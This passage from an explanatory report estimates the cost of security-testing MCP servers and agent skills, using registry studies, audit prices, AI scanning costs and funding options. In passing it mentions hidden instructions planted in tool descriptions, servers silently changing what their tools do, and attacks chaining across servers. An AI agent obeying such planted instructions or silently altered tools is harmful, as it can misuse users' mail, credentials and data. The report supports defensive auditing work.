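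Padilla names no funder. He spent about ten weeks on the research. If he worked full time, that would have cost roughly $160,000 at the rate Trail of Bits charged for the OpenSSL audit, or less than $400 for each server tested. The tests were much shallower than an audit, however, and did not cover servers that run only on a user's own computer.

The third study, *Same Name, Different Server*, covers the whole official registry as of August 2026. Its author, Obada Kraishan of Texas Tech University, collected 72,606 version records for 21,643 servers and scanned the source code of 14,353. Kraishan does not name a funder either.

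The scanner reported a severe weakness in 11.1% of the servers whose code it analyzed. After checking 294 of its findings by hand, Kraishan estimated that the true figure was about 7.6%. Most of these servers accepted network connections without proper protection. The scanner found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, the attack that Invariant Labs made famous, though it could have missed disguised instructions.

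The study focused on how servers change between versions. Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed what they advertised while keeping the same identifiers. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so users can't tell from it whether a new version of a mail server's "read message" tool can also delete messages. Servers with these changes had almost three times the odds of a severe weakness. The changes may not cause the weaknesses, but a registry could use them as an easy way to choose which servers to test first.

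### The price of auditing everything

Auditing each of the 10,121 servers in the SCAN-MCP study once, at about $20,000 per audit, would cost about $202 million. That is nearly 30 times what Alpha-Omega spent on all open-source security in 2025. Ada Logics spent four hours on each of its 25 AI projects. At that rate, testing the servers would take 40,484 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

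The task looks much larger with the newest count of 78,140 listings, which would cost about $1.6 billion to audit. Even at last summer's growth rate, spending four hours on each new server would keep almost a hundred reviewers busy seven days a week, without rechecking any server they had already reviewed.

These sums count every server equally, but people install a few far more often than the rest. AgentMarketIndex found download counts for 24,806 listings. The top 200 accounted for 84.9% of the 99 million downloads in 30 days, and the top ten for 65%. Auditing those 200 would cost $4 million. That is more than three times what Alpha-Omega spent on audits in 2025, but less than a third of the $12.5 million that AI and technology companies gave in March.

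The ranking is only a rough guide to which servers to audit. It counts downloads of the package that each listing names, which other software may also use. The top ten include a general-purpose package for handling colours. Two Amazon servers have identical counts, presumably because they share a package. The index also has no figures for servers that run only as online services, which made up half the registry in August. A sponsor would need usage data from the companies that make agents to find the most popular of these online servers.

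Popularity is also a poor measure of how much harm a server could do. A server with 300 users might hold the passwords to 300 company mailboxes, and attackers may prefer to target it if sponsors have tested all the better-known servers. Servers outside the top 200 accounted for about 15 million of the downloads in those 30 days.

Skill downloads are less concentrated. The top tenth of ClawHub's skills, about 6,500, received 46.9% of downloads, according to Xiong and Zhang. Having experts spend half an hour on each would cost about $1.3 million at the OpenSSL rate and cover less than half of downloads. Feedback from other users is little help in judging the rest, since 78% of the skills had no stars or comments. Yet 85% of the skills the researchers could read contained text that suggested powerful actions, such as running commands or using the network.

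Many listings would be a waste of an auditor's time. Afsar tried to start 400 randomly chosen servers that run locally and come from the npm package registry. Of these, 37.5% failed to start and another 13.3% needed credentials. Afsar tried each server only once, so some of the failures may have been temporary. Earlier, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) collected 17,630 marketplace entries for *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* and found that more than half were invalid or of little value. Of the servers they kept, 21.9% had been inactive for over a year. A registry can warn users about abandoned servers or remove them without paying for an audit.

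### What AI takes off the bill

AI can do the first search for far less than an expert would charge. The table applies several prices to the SCAN-MCP collection and to the 200 most downloaded servers:

| Kind of test | Price each | 10,121 servers | 200 servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored audit | $20,000 | $202 million | $4 million |
| Snyk's test by AI agents | $4,000 | $40 million | $800,000 |
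| Four hours of expert review | $1,600 | $16 million | $320,000 |
| Average task in DARPA's contest | $152 | $1.5 million | $30,000 |
| First stage of SCAN-MCP | 6 cents | $631 | $12 |

These tests differ greatly in depth. Snyk sells its test for web applications, and the systems in DARPA's contest worked on programs in C and Java. Zha and colleagues' $631 estimate covers only the stage in which SCAN-MCP finds the code behind each tool, at $0.007 per tool. The later stages cost more but are also cheap. Judging whether one tool could affect another cost about 0.04 cents per pair, or 19 cents in total for all the pairs in a server with 22 tools.

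Checking reports costs more than searching for flaws. In the pilot with GitHub, Microsoft's researchers took about an hour to check each report. At that pace, checking the 27,123 SCAN-MCP reports would take one person more than 13 years and cost about $10.8 million at the OpenSSL rate. The work would take two-thirds as long as reviewing every server for four hours each. The hours would be more productive, since most of the reports are probably real, but experts would still be needed to check the AI's findings.

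Fixing the flaws would take even longer. At eight hours each, the estimated 22,400 real flaws would require almost 90 years of full-time developer work. Even leading projects are already falling behind on repairs. *Agentic AI Momentum Report* (Boysel, 2026) tracked 116 open-source agent projects and found that the number of unpatched CVEs had grown about 2.6 times in six months.

The bill is much more manageable for 200 servers. If each had as many flaws as the servers in the SCAN-MCP study, an AI search would produce about 540 reports, of which about 440 would be real. Checking all the reports would cost about $215,000, and fixing the real flaws would cost about $1.4 million. Popular servers are often larger, so they may have more flaws. Even with three times as many, the total would be about $5 million, including repairs. Audits of the same servers would cost $4 million, which would cover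 only part of the repairs.

A sponsor can also choose to catch more flaws by having reviewers spend more time checking reports. When Zha and colleagues turned off the filters that discard weak reports, SCAN-MCP found 44 more real flaws in the 100 servers they examined. But it also produced 369 more reports, so a reviewer would have had to read more than eight of them for each extra flaw. The additional reading may be worthwhile for a server that handles payments, but probably not for one that looks up the weather.

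### How soon a result expires

*Same Name, Different Server* found that at least half of the servers that ever changed what they advertised first did so less than a day after publication. After only eleven months, the registry held an average of more than three versions per server. Auditing every version at $20,000 each would have cost about $1.45 billion.

Most of those versions don't need a full audit, because a corrected description is much less likely to add a security flaw than new code for handling passwords. Testers could also focus on the servers that change most often. Afsar cites a study by Bharti that followed 19,099 servers for 89 days and found that the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes. Testers who watched only those servers would miss the other 39%, including changes to a rarely updated server that suddenly moves to a new owner's computer.

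A security test result can become outdated even if the server stays the same, because a new model or an extra tool can change what the agent does. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines the risks of combining skills that are safe separately, using 1,520 skills from ClawHub. Those skills make about 1.15 million possible pairs, and the next skill added would create another 1,520. Nobody needs to test every pair, since most users will never install both skills in a given pair. A company can instead test the combinations it uses.

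Repeated tests may be better than one large audit. Suppose a mail server has 26 new versions a year, and each has a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw. Even if an audit in January finds every existing flaw, the chance that the server gains at least one new serious flaw by the end of the year is 1 − 0.98²⁶, or 41%. If someone briefly checks each version and catches half of the new flaws before release, the chance falls to 23%.

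A sponsor could buy 50 hours of expert time for $20,000 at the OpenSSL rate. An auditor might spend 20 hours on the most important code, one hour on each of the 26 new versions, and the last four hours retesting the complete agent after its model changes. The initial 20-hour review would be less thorough than a 50-hour audit, so it might miss a hard-to-find old flaw. A single large audit is still better for code that rarely changes.

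### Five ways to pay for it

Several arrangements could pay for more testing, and each would leave out different software:

| Arrangement | Who would pay | Who would choose the targets | What would remain uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Large companies that use agents | The companies or a committee they appoint | Servers that few of them use |
| Registry checks and fees | Authors or the registry's backers | Nobody, if every listing gets the same check | Complex flaws and servers listed elsewhere |
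| Published private audits | Companies that already test | Each company, for its own needs | Servers that no large company uses |
| Paid maintainers | Sponsors or large users | Whoever pays the salaries | Mistakes that maintainers miss in their own code |
| AI scanning with funded triage | AI labs for the search, sponsors for the people | The labs, unless sponsors set the list | Attacks across several servers |

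A pooled fund could start with the Agentic AI Foundation. If its 213 members equally shared the $4 million cost of auditing 200 servers, each would pay just under $19,000. That is more than the smallest members' annual dues, so the large companies would have to pay more. They may be willing to, because a serious flaw in a popular server could affect many of their products. But the plan that followed Log4Shell shows how long companies can spend deciding what to fund. A published rule, such as testing the most used servers first and then those that handle mail or payments, would leave them fewer decisions to negotiate.

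Registries can reach small authors because they can check every server or skill before listing it, but their current practices differ widely. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) describes how ClawHub combines scanners with checks by a language model, whereas the marketplace SkillsMP provides no evaluation data for its skills. Strict checks at one registry would also have limited reach, since Guo and colleagues found that only 6.9% of projects were in four or more marketplaces.

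Fees would raise little unless they were high enough to drive authors away. A yearly fee of $10 on all 78,140 listings would bring in about $780,000, enough for 39 audits or about a minute and a half of expert time per server. A fee for each new version would be worse, because authors would have to pay to publish security fixes. A registry could more sensibly ask its corporate backers to pay for basic checks, and it could require authors to record every change in their tools. It could also make agents ask for the user's consent again when a server moves to a different host, as *Same Name, Different Server* proposes.

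Publishing private audits would cost the least, because companies have already paid for them. Even a short notice with the version, the date, the parts tested and the number of flaws fixed would save the next company some work. Companies may still refuse for fear of blame if an audited server later fails, or may publish only favourable results. A foundation could collect the reports and remove the companies' names, but it would have to confirm that the flaws were fixed before releasing details.

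Paid maintainers cost about as much as audits but do more of the work after a flaw is found. At $200,000 a year each, 20 engineers could be hired for a year with the $4 million that 200 audits would cost. Each engineer could look after ten servers, spending about half a day a week on each, and could check every new version and write fixes. An engineer who works on the same code every week can still overlook a basic programming mistake, as OpenSSL's developers did with Heartbleed, so the most sensitive servers would also need an occasional outside audit.

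AI scanning with funded triage offers the most repairs for the money, if the sponsor's budget covers people as well as computing. A lab could scan the 200 most-used servers for very little, while a foundation paid engineers to remove false alarms, combine duplicate reports and help write patches. The foundation should also help choose the targets, so that the lab doesn't scan only famous software. The scans would still miss some dangers. SCAN-MCP examines chains of tools within one server, so it can't find an attack that starts in a mail server and ends in a calendar server. It also assumes that each server's author is honest.

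None of these arrangements would cover testing a company's own agent, with its particular model, permissions and servers. The company would still have to pay for that testing, but it could cost less if others had already tested the parts.

Changing the default settings in development kits could prevent many flaws without any testing. *Same Name, Different Server* estimates that 7.6% of servers have a severe weakness. Most of those servers were exposed to the network, often through settings copied from templates. Kraishan recommends that new servers accept connections only from the same computer unless the developer decides otherwise. Padilla wants the kits to require authentication by default for servers on the internet.

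Afsar's results suggest that developers follow rules when the software enforces them. All 2,766 tools on the servers that started met the protocol's required format, but 59% lacked the optional labels that show an agent whether a tool can delete or change something. The kits' maintainers could make safer settings standard for a small fraction of the cost of 200 audits. Developers of existing servers would still have to adopt the new settings, and some stopped maintaining their servers long ago.
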